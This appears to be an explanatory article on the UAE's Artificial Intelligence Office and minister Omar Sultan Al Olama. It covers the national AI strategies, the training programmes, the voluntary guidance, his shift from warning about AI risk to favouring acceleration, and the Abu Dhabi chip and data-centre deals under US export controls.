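# The UAE Artificial Intelligence Office and the world's first AI minister

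## The first AI minister, the national strategy and training, from 2017

The Artificial Intelligence Office of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was a small federal office under the country's prime minister. It served the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, a post the UAE created in October 2017, before any other country had one. Omar Sultan Al Olama has held it since then. The office drew up a national strategy, ran training schemes, published guidance and represented the country at international meetings. In June 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the prime minister approved a federal authority to take over the office's functions, with Al Olama as its chairman.

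### How the federation works

The UAE consists of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which are the most powerful, and the smaller Ajman, Fujairah, Ras Al Khaimah, Sharjah and Umm Al Quwain. Each has its own ruler and government. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which ratifies federal laws. Substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, and according to MEED, a business publication on the Middle East, those five must include both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The rulers elect one of themselves as president, by convention the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the president appoints a prime minister, by convention the ruler of Dubai. The current president is Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and the prime minister is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum.

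The prime minister heads the Cabinet, the executive branch of the federation. The Federal National Council, a kind of parliament with 40 members, examines bills and can question ministers, but its role in lawmaking is advisory, according to the UAE Embassy's *Political System & Governance*. The constitution makes each minister personally responsible to the president and the Supreme Council, as the UAE Government explains.

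A minister of state sits in the Cabinet, usually without a full ministry to run. The title is used loosely. On the UAE Cabinet's list of members, one minister of state is responsible for foreign trade, another for AI, and some have no subject in their title. The UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Law No. 1* (1972), which divides powers among the federal ministries and which the government amended as recently as 2023, lists no ministry of artificial intelligence, although several newspapers wrote of a new "ministry" in 2017. The Cabinet can create and close a minister of state's office without a new law. It set one up by resolution in 2013 and repealed that resolution with *Cabinet Resolution No. (73) of 2020*.

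### A strategy first, then a minister

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launched the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in mid-October 2017, before he had named anyone to carry it out. The strategy was part of Centennial 2071, a programme to make the UAE the best country in the world by the centenary of its founding. The short, broad announcement, *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017), listed transport, healthcare, space exploration, water, education and agriculture among the sectors that would benefit. It projected savings of 50% from less paperwork and simpler transactions, but did not explain how it reached that figure. It also promised a legal framework for people and machines working together.

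On 19 October, in a cabinet reshuffle, the prime minister gave the job to Al Olama, then 27. The stated aim was to make the UAE the country best prepared for AI. According to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, Al Olama had been deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office and managing director of the World Government Summit, the annual Dubai conference where the government presents its plans to foreign officials and executives. He has a degree in business administration and a diploma in project management. He had also been secretary general of an international drone racing body for two years.

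According to his official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he worked on Centennial 2071 and the AI strategy before his appointment. So the prime minister gave the plan to one of the staff who had helped draft it, rather than to a computer scientist or a regulator. That seems a reasonable choice for a post that relied mainly on persuading other ministries.

His later posts suggest that his influence comes mainly from Dubai and the federal Prime Minister's Office. In February 2023 the Dubai Media Office reported that Sheikh Mohammed had made him director-general of the Prime Minister's Office in addition to his ministerial duties. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* also lists him as director-general of the office of Dubai's crown prince. He is vice chair of the World Government Summit, deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation,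 chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, and vice chairman of both a federal committee on digital government and a Dubai committee on future technology. The only Abu Dhabi institution in his official biography is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), where he sits on an advisory board.

As a result, Al Olama has had far better access to the prime minister than the size of the AI Office would suggest. It is also often hard to tell in which capacity he is acting, since a scheme he opens may belong to the federal government, to Dubai or to a chamber of commerce.

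### What Strategy 2031 set out to do

The Cabinet adopted a much fuller plan in April 2019, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. The goal has two wordings in the same document. In Al Olama's foreword the UAE is to become one of the leading nations in AI by 2031; in the executive summary it is to become the world leader. Neither comes with a measure by which anyone could tell in 2031 whether the country had got there. Eight objectives follow:

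1. Build a reputation as an AI destination, with a "UAI" brand and a seal of approval for companies and products.
2. Make priority industries more competitive through pilot projects that the government funds or brokers.
3. Develop a home market of AI firms, with an accelerator for start-ups and incentives for foreign companies.
4. Use AI in government services.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI creates.
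6. Bring leading researchers to work with local industry, partly through short visits.
7. Provide the data and computing that would make the country a test bed.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The government treated the last four as foundations, the second to fourth as activity built on them, and reputation as the top layer.

The AI Office's part in this was modest. It was to "help broker new partnerships, particularly in education and governance", support other ministries that wanted to use AI, and train people. The office acts as a broker when a company or researcher needs something only the state holds, such as hospital records or access to a busy airport. It finds the relevant state body, brings the two together, and sometimes pays for a first trial.

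Tuberculosis screening is the best example in the strategy. Foreign nationals in the UAE must have a chest X-ray for the disease, which gives the health service a large, steady supply of images. The AI Office funded research into an algorithm to read them and launched a pilot at a United Nations data forum in 2018. The website of the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, which oversees the strategy, lists the project among the country's advances, but a page that includes plans from 2022 still describes it as one that "aims to develop" a working system.

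The strategy gives the office no budget of its own. The only large fund it mentions, the AED 2 billion Mohammed bin Rashid Innovation Fund, was a possible partner. The strategy also openly describes the UAE's weak starting position. The country had 537 public datasets, compared with 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada, and ranked 35th in the world for research spending.

The government chose five priority sectors for pilots: resources and energy, logistics and transport, tourism and hospitality, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The first three were existing strengths. Healthcare and cybersecurity were smaller bets. Healthcare was included because a very mixed population and good patient data might support research into rare diseases. The government left out finance and construction, although it expected some of the largest gains there, because it thought priorities should also reflect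 assets that other countries lack, like a port or an oil industry.

### Where the AED 335 billion comes from

In the foreword, Al Olama wrote that the plan would generate up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth. This figure is easy to mistake for a forecast.

The strategy team began with the national accounts, which divide the country's output by industry, and reviewed what the AI applications of the day could do in each industry. They then assumed the maximum possible automation in every industry and added up the additional output, which came to AED 335 billion, an increase of 26%. As the government describes it, the method does not estimate how quickly firms would adopt the technology or when they would finish, and it does not deduct the cost of the systems. The result is an upper limit on what the technology of about 2018 could have added under perfect adoption. The foreword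 uses the figure in a sentence about 2031, with only the words "up to" to indicate these conditions.

Beside its figure of AED 335 billion, the government printed an estimate by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion by 2030. PwC used a different method, based on yearly productivity gains that build up over time. The government cautioned that the similarity between the two totals is almost a coincidence, and the percentages support this. If AED 335 billion is 26% of output, the economy is worth about AED 1.3 trillion. PwC's AED 353 billion is 13.6% of GDP, which implies an economy of about AED 2.6 trillion, twice as large. As a share of the economy, PwC's gain is therefore about half the government's, and PwC's summary gave it as an upper figure, "up to" 13.6%.

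The government used the same numbers to help choose priority sectors, not always convincingly. It cited a potential gain of AED 136 billion in "services and trade" as a significant reason to choose tourism. That sum matches the combined entries for finance, professional and other services (AED 103 billion) and retail trade (AED 33 billion) in its breakdown by industry, which lists hospitality separately. The case for tourism therefore rests on gains in banks, offices and shops, plus a hope that AI tools for tourists would spread to them.

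### The council and the wider brief

In early 2018, the Cabinet formed the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence, with Al Olama as chair and ten members who together represented every emirate. The council's task was to work out where AI could be used in government and education and what infrastructure that would need, according to The National's *UAE Cabinet forms Artificial Intelligence Council*. It first met in March 2018, according to the Government of Ras Al Khaimah's *UAE Council of Artificial Intelligence Discusses UAE Leadership and Citizen Wellbeing* (2018). The council later took on blockchain, a way of keeping shared records across many computers, and the Cabinet assigned it to oversee Strategy 2031.

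After a renewal in 2021, the members of the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain included senior officials from the energy and industry ministries, the telecoms regulator and the statistics centre. These officials can change what their own organisations do, which the AI Office could not do for them. The council lists among the advances of the strategy's first phase a federally funded computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, an open data portal, an AI course with the University of Oxford for government staff, and the launch of MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi institution. As of 2022, it had planned 63 initiatives under 12 subcommittees for the second phase, but these figures don't show how many were carried out.

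In July 2020, during the pandemic, the prime minister expanded Al Olama's title to Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. The main result of this wider role was the Digital Economy Strategy of 2022. According to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet approves establishment of UAE Council for Digital Economy*, the strategy aims to double the digital economy's share of GDP from 9.7% to 19.4% within ten years, through more than 30 initiatives and a second council chaired by Al Olama.

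This target looks firmer than anything in Strategy 2031 because it has a baseline and a deadline, but official accounts of it differ. In the same announcement, the prime minister spoke of raising the sector's contribution "by 20 percent", which, taken literally, would bring it to less than 12% of GDP. In Al Olama's official biography, the doubling applies to non-oil GDP, where the starting share was 11.7%. One of the strategy's tasks was to define the digital economy and decide how to measure it, so the Cabinet set the target before it had a definition. A wider definition could account for part of the measured growth.

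### Training: enrolments and results

Training was the part of the strategy that the AI Office could come closest to carrying out alone. The government had a pressing reason for it, because the automation behind the AED 335 billion would also change or remove jobs. Strategy 2031 draws on a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that 43% of work activities in the UAE could be automated. Automation might affect nearly 300,000 jobs in government and administrative services, about 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. Around 70% of employed Emiratis worked for the state. In a 2016 survey, 54% of Emirati workers named administration as their ideal future role, which was the work software was most likely to take over. The government added that such estimates rely on American job descriptions and could be wrong for the UAE.

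The office ran its courses as the National Programme for Artificial Intelligence. The first large one was a free summer camp in 2018, open to residents, where more than 5,000 people learned the basics of AI and did some practical work. The office repeated the camp in later years. It also aimed to give further training to a third of the country's science and engineering graduates each year, about 2,000 students, and to train every government minister and director-general. From late 2018, other officials could take a longer course that ended with a project based on their own job.

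That final project is the closest thing in the strategy to evidence of learning. For the camp there is only an attendance figure, with no information on what participants could do afterwards or whether any changed jobs. The 5,000 attendees equal less than 2% of the 300,000 jobs in question. A summer course can still be a useful introduction to the subject, which is how the government presented it, but it is not a retraining programme.

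The numbers grew in 2021 with the National Programme for Coders, for which the government's partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and NVIDIA. The goals, which the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid declares 29 October as a day that honours coding* repeats, were to "train and attract" 100,000 programmers and to create 1,000 major digital companies within five years, a period that ended in 2026. Because the first goal counts both those trained and those attracted, an experienced programmer who moves to Dubai counts the same as a resident who has learned to code from nothing, so even reaching 100,000 would not show how many people the programme had taught.

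Sheikh Mohammed had launched an earlier scheme, One Million Arab Coders, in October 2017 for young people across the Arab world. The Dubai Media Office later credited it with five million hours of training, 76,000 workshops and 100,000 graduations. Graduations are better evidence than enrolments because they require finishing the course. But 100,000 is a tenth of the number in the scheme's name, and the figure doesn't show how many graduates found work as programmers.

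AI became a subject in government schools, from kindergarten to the final grade, in the school year that began in 2025. This is the newest measure and the one with the widest reach. Some years earlier, the council had listed AI in the school curriculum among its achievements, without giving details. The Ministry of Education has legal authority over the national curriculum, so the AI Office could argue for the subject but could not introduce it. It is too early to judge the measure, because the first pupils to take AI through all their school years will finish in the late 2030s, well after the strategy's end date. For adults, the government later focused mainly on its own workforce, with a programme for 80,000 federal employees.

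### Was the post a piece of branding?

The suspicion that the AI post was a publicity exercise dates from the appointment itself. The New Arab's *Three more ministries added to UAE's mammoth government* (2017) listed the post among "unorthodox" additions that already included happiness, tolerance and youth, and mentioned it alongside a robot police officer and a flying taxi. The article did not call the post a publicity exercise, and its one remark about national prestige concerned the country's mission to Mars, but the suspicion is easy to infer. The government's own strategy reinforces it, since reputation is the first of the eight objectives and the country's "first steps" were to "build a strong brand".

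The government gave a fair reply in the same pages, writing that the first objective depends heavily on the other seven and that a brand campaign would need something real to advertise. By that standard, the office did more than a publicity post would have required. It put officials from every emirate on one council, paid for at least one medical pilot, ran courses year after year and, through the council, contributed to the country's data protection law. The prime minister widened the post in 2020 and gave its holder a full federal authority in 2026, which suggests that he considered it more than a slogan. None of this proves that the office achieved results. A government may enlarge a post because it values the work or the attention, and this one probably valued both.

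Other governments have since created similar posts. France gave a junior minister responsibility for AI and digital affairs in September 2024. Canada appointed a Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025, and Kazakhstan set up a ministry for AI and digital development later that year. The only visible link between these posts and the UAE's is that they came later. All three were created about seven years or more after Al Olama's appointment, and after ChatGPT had made AI a subject that any cabinet had to assign to someone.

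## Non-binding rules at home and diplomacy abroad, 2019 to 2026

The last of Strategy 2031's eight objectives was strong governance and effective regulation. In practice, the AI Office wrote guidance, which no court or regulator enforces, and left binding rules to other parts of the state. Al Olama has defended this approach for years, mainly by arguing that a government can do lasting damage if it blocks a technology too early.

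### Al Olama's case against early rules

One of his examples is the printing press. In November 2023, he said that the Middle East had banned it for 200 years (Fortune, 2023). Calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars expected false copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see first how the press would affect other societies. Al Olama compared the first two fears to today's worries about job losses and misinformation.

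Historians doubt that the ban was as complete as he suggests. Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from the 1490s, and any restriction mainly concerned texts in Arabic script. His point about the harm of delay may still hold, but the story illustrates only one kind of mistake. Governments also harmed people by acting too late on asbestos and leaded petrol.

Al Olama still saw a role for governments, and told the same audience that they have a duty to hold the centre ground. A month earlier he had given almost the opposite warning, which The National summed up in the headline *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (2023). He described the fears about AI then as ones "that we need to address and look at now".

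By April 2025 his emphasis had changed. According to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*, he said the UAE would focus on speeding up the development and adoption of AI over the next decade rather than get caught in a debate over regulation versus innovation.

He gave the most general version of his argument at a United Nations (UN) meeting in July 2026, where he asked governments to stop regulating the technology and govern its impact and results instead, according to Al Bayan's *عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي للأمم المتحدة* (2026). Under a rule on results, for example, the health regulator would judge a hospital that uses a model to read scans by its patients' outcomes, whereas a rule on the technology might require the developer of any very capable model to test it before release.

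This approach has advantages. The health regulator already knows medicine, and its rule doesn't need rewriting whenever a new model appears. The approach works less well for harms that belong to no single sector, such as a general-purpose model helping someone attack a power grid. In such a case, the damage has already happened by the time there is a result to govern. The approach also depends on someone having the power to measure results and punish bad ones, and the UAE's AI guidance gives nobody that power.

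### The guidance, from Dubai's principles to the Charter

The first document came from Dubai rather than the federal government. In January 2019 Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital government office, published a set of AI principles under the headings of ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. It also published more detailed ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or operate AI systems. Under the guidelines, the people who design, build and deploy a system are responsible for what it does, never the system itself. Operators should also tell people when AI has made a significant decision about them. Smart Dubai added a voluntary tool that organisations could use to score their own systems, with no consequences for a poor score.

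The AI Office's National Programme for Artificial Intelligence and a government council on digital wellbeing then published the federal guide to deepfakes in 2021. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos faked with AI. The guide is for the general public and explains how to recognise a fake, which uses are harmless and where to report harmful ones. It is consumer advice, so nobody can be in breach of it.

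In December 2022 the AI Office issued federal ethics principles and guidelines for developers and users. These are also voluntary and largely follow the Dubai list (fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability), adding privacy and care for the environment. The office's April 2023 guide to generative AI was mainly meant to get people to use tools such as ChatGPT. It collects a hundred practical uses for them, along with advice on their risks.

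The Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, released in 2024, sets out twelve short principles for anyone who develops or uses AI in the country, including human oversight, action against algorithmic bias, and respect for treaties and existing law. According to Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI charter to lead in artificial intelligence by 2031*, the AI Office wanted the Charter to uphold high standards of safety and privacy and to increase public trust, and Al Olama presented it as a guarantee of "the highest levels of protection" for individuals and communities. The Charter has no penalties or complaints procedure, so it cannot guarantee that protection. Only the principle about existing law can be enforced, and only through those laws.

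In Strategy 2031, the UAE Government promised to go "beyond abstract statements to useable guidelines", drawing on what it learned from pilot projects. But the national Charter of 2024 is less specific than Dubai's guidelines of 2019, and less useful to an engineer.

### The promised law and the laws that apply

The original 2017 plan went further than guidance. The government's page on the *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* lists five themes, the last of which includes issuing "a government law on the safe use of AI". The page gives no title, number or date for such a law, and no general federal AI law appears to have followed. Al Olama did not name one when he described the country's approach at the UN in July 2026 or in a television interview that October.

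AI is still subject to other laws. The one closest to the minister's philosophy is a 2018 federal law on projects of a "future nature". It lets the Cabinet temporarily license a technology that no legislation covers yet, so officials can watch a trial before writing permanent rules. In 2023, for instance, the Cabinet gave the Chinese company WeRide a preliminary national licence to test self-driving vehicles on public roads.

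The cybercrime law of 2021 is much stricter. Anyone who alters a picture or recording to defame or insult another person faces at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both. This covers many deepfakes, although the offence applies whether or not AI was used. The law also makes it a crime to spread false news online, and human rights organisations have criticised it as a threat to free speech. In September 2025 the country's media regulator, the UAE Media Council, said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval violates its content standards.

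One binding rule does address AI directly, but it applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law. The regulation, added in 2023, covers autonomous systems that process personal data. Organisations there must tell people when they use such a system and meet further conditions for high-risk uses. The federal data protection law applies more widely, to personal data in general.

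In the October 2026 interview with CNBC, Al Olama said the UAE already has regulation that is proactive without being restrictive. According to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026), he added that no other country has such rules, and that they keep the technology from getting out of control or spreading misinformation.

"Proactive" fairly describes the 2018 licensing law. "Not restrictive" is accurate for companies that build AI, but people who publish with it can go to prison under the cybercrime law, which is also the country's main protection against misinformation. The claim to be unique is wrong. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI in the same month Dubai did, and Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes the technology and sets no penalties. The claim about control has the least support, because none of the federal laws described here requires a developer to test a powerful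 model before release or report a serious failure.

Critics of soft regulation object that guidance without enforcement protects nobody. Firms that already behave well will follow the Charter, but the firms that people need protection from can ignore it. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system can't complain under the Charter and has to rely on an older law, if one applies.

Defenders reply that early statutes go out of date, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act is a good example. It had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

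That is a reason to keep a law short and general, but not to do without one. A duty to report serious accidents, or a right to have a human review an automated decision, would still make sense today if it had been adopted in 2017. The reply is also weaker in the UAE than elsewhere, because a government that can amend its laws quickly has less to fear from outdated ones. At the UN in July, Al Olama praised a new system that uses AI to draft legislation faster.

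A better defence may be that the state owns or influences many of the country's largest companies and can correct them without a statute. But this would happen in private, and a member of the public could not rely on it.

### Risk, company accountability and weapons

In the October interview, Al Olama called his position "cautious optimism". He accepted that AI carries risks but found the international debate far too pessimistic, and he ruled out doom scenarios. He said the UAE would not "press the brakes" or ask companies to stop. When recent leaks and security breaches at AI companies came up, he said that people greatly exaggerate what the systems can do.

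Some of the people building those systems had just argued for more restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments or other outsiders to do it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward "at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful, so some scepticism is healthy. Still, it is odd for a government to dismiss a request for restraint from the companies it would restrain.

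His argument about accountability is stronger. He objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", because the word suggests non-profit institutions that work for the public good and carry no liability, when they are businesses looking for revenue. He would rather discuss how to hold them responsible than whether the technology is dangerous. But the two questions are hard to separate, because how much a company should answer for depends on how much harm its product can do. The AI Office's own documents also don't make any company liable.

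He does accept some limits. In September 2026 he set out red lines for AI at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce in San Francisco (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*). These red lines are not binding unless a government makes them rules.

The change since 2023 is large, though mostly one of emphasis. In 2023 Al Olama warned of catastrophe if regulation came too late. That November the UAE also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union (EU) recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. By 2026 the models were far more capable, and he was warning mainly against pessimism.

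Al Olama made an exception for weapons, asking for rules on the technology before harm occurs. In October 2026, he said that the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*). This is consistent with his wish to regulate particular uses of AI, since weapons are one such use.

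Omran Sharaf, another Emirati official, who had led the UAE's mission to Mars, had already raised the difficulty with such rules. *World must ensure AI weapons do not fall into wrong hands* (The National, 2025) reports that he told delegates in Geneva that almost everything is becoming "a dual-use technology", with both civilian and military uses. States can no longer assume that only governments will own such technology.

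The UAE's record on the subject is more hesitant than Al Olama's appeal. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, and the UAE was one of eight countries that abstained. The UAE also has its own arms industry, led by the state-owned EDGE Group, which makes drones, but Al Olama's appeal to the major powers leaves open what a smaller producer should do.

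Five weeks after his remarks, governments at UN talks in Geneva committed to developing regulations for autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russian opposition weakened the text, and rights groups had wanted more. There is no sign that his appeal affected the outcome.

### The proposal for an international panel

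The AI Office's most ambitious diplomatic idea, set out in the 2019 strategy, was to turn expert roundtables on AI into a permanent intergovernmental body. The idea grew out of a meeting at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2018, where more than 100 experts discussed how governments should handle AI. In March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a similar body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The UAE offered to help France set it up.

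In the strategy, the government hoped that the body would prepare the ground for future regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner", but the office never issued an enforceable rule at home.

France went ahead with Canada instead, and their project became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. The UAE was not a founding member. The UN later took up the idea. In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Al Olama to a 39-member advisory body on AI, drawn mostly from universities, companies and governments. In its final report of September 2024, the group recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

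Something close to the 2019 proposal now exists, and Al Olama had a small part in it. His contribution cannot be measured, because he was one of 39 people and many others had proposed the same thing. The UN panel reviews evidence but cannot make rules, so it lacks the "enforceable" part of the proposal.

Al Olama shared responsibility for this diplomacy with the foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi. Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025) records that the UAE sent Al Zeyoudi to the launch of the dialogue in New York. Al Olama attended the first full session in Geneva in July 2026 on behalf of the president, according to Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). He also met Guterres and promised the UAE's support for the UN's work on AI.

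Besides the need to govern results, his other theme in Geneva was the distribution of power. Combs (2026) reported in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* that he wanted governments to prioritize access to technology and infrastructure. He also warned against the concentration of technological power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*.

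Many governments shared his priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, sent only working-level officials, so the dialogue could hardly settle how to hold those companies accountable. A second session will follow in New York in 2027.

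### The AI summits after Bletchley

The UAE also took part in the separate series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and signed non-binding texts at three of them. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and in Seoul in May 2024 it joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. It did not sign the shorter Seoul Declaration, also non-binding, which came from a leaders' session with only ten countries and the EU. In Paris in February 2025 it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

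The most concrete safety promises from the UAE came from two Abu Dhabi organisations, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre. In Seoul they joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising to define which risks from their most advanced models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These commitments are voluntary, like the Charter that the AI Office issued in the same year, but outsiders can check whether an organisation has published its thresholds, and the Charter contains nothing comparable to check.

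By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, much of the discussion had moved from safety to adoption. Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026) summarises a panel where a UAE minister pointed out that the country ranked first in Microsoft's report on AI diffusion, a measure of how widely people use the technology. An American adviser on the same panel spoke about building data centres and cutting red tape. Al Olama's shift from warnings to acceleration therefore followed a wider change among governments, which probably contributed to it.

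### What the Dubai meetings produced

The UAE's World Government Summit (now the World Governments Summit) has had at least one substantial result. For the 2019 edition, the AI Office worked with several international organisations, including UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. During that summit, an OECD expert group held the last of its four meetings in Dubai and completed its proposal for a set of AI principles. The OECD's members adopted the principles in May 2019, the G20 countries drew on them a month later, and many governments have used them since. Dubai contributed as a host, as the experts had done most of the work in Paris and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

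The Dubai AI Retreat has produced fewer visible results. More than 150 officials and experts attended in April 2025 and held four closed-door roundtables, so outsiders cannot tell what the discussions achieved. In his opening speech, Al Olama called for "frictionless AI" and said that every new company in the country should be "AI-first", but he attached no rule or budget to either.

The retreat was part of Dubai AI Week, which had over 180 speakers and more than 150 sessions and workshops (Dubai Protocol, 2025). The week's most tangible announcement was the telecoms company du's plan to build an AED 2 billion data centre with Microsoft, a commercial deal that the two companies could have signed without a conference.

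## Chips, data centres and Abu Dhabi's institutions, 2023 to 2026

The UAE's biggest AI projects have gone ahead largely without the AI Office. Institutions in Abu Dhabi hold the money and the computing power. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs three of them.

### Who controls the money, research and computing

Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council plans the emirate's AI research, infrastructure and investment. The president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created it in January 2024 and made Sheikh Tahnoun its chairman. It is separate from the federal AI council that Al Olama chairs.

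Two months later Abu Dhabi set up MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI companies, data centres and chips. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it too. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, which builds and runs much of the country's AI computing. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs and controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's other shareholders include Mubadala and Microsoft. Neither MGX nor G42 has a known formal tie to the AI Office.

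The research institutions are also Abu Dhabi's. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, chairs the trustees of MBZUAI, the AI university the emirate founded in 2019. Al Olama's advisory seat there is his only known position in any of these bodies. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also chairs the arms maker EDGE. Since April 2024 Al Bannai has also advised the president on advanced technology, with the rank of minister, in a post separate from Al Olama's.

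TII made the country's best-known AI model, Falcon. In 2023 a version of it briefly led a popular ranking of models that anyone can download. Later versions were mostly smaller, including Falcon 3 in December 2024, which can run on a laptop, and an Arabic model, Falcon-H1 Arabic, in January 2026. In 2023 a G42 company built Jais, a model for Arabic and English, with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras. Jais 2 followed in December 2025. As of late 2026, none of these models competes with the best American systems or the best Chinese open ones. They are more useful for work in Arabic and on modest hardware.

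### From Huawei to Microsoft

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips AI needs, so the US government has a large say in what Abu Dhabi can build. Since October 2023 exporters have needed licences to ship such chips to parts of the Middle East. According to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, the US thought Chinese companies might obtain technology through the region that they could not buy directly.

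The main worry was G42, which had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and had invested in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February G42 said it had divested from China and was accepting American constraints, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

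In April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies promised a $1 billion fund for developers. They also signed a security agreement negotiated with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft planned to supply G42 with chips and with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Members of Congress who wanted a harder line on China were uneasy about this plan because copying weights is easier than smuggling chips.

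### Two American approaches, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them, and most countries, including the UAE, had a quota. The standard quota was about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, enough for less than a tenth of a one-gigawatt site.

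Approved data centres could have received more chips. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the type of approval depended on where a company had its headquarters. Companies from close allies could seek "universal" approval to build in most of the world, while firms from countries like the UAE could only seek "national" approval. Microsoft could therefore have expanded in Abu Dhabi on better terms than G42.

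The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Days later, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW. G42 was to lead the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to chips.

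The licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. Then, in July 2026, it dropped the licence requirement for a short list of buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
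- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence. MGX is not on the list, although the department promised to review applications involving it favourably. To keep their status after April 2027 without a new application, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies". The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean a new headquarters, American owners or something else, and Abu Dhabi would find some options much harder to accept than others.

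The Authority Al Olama chairs is a federal agency, so under the first item on the list it can presumably buy advanced chips without a licence, if the government gives it the money.

### Does the rule on remote use reach the UAE?

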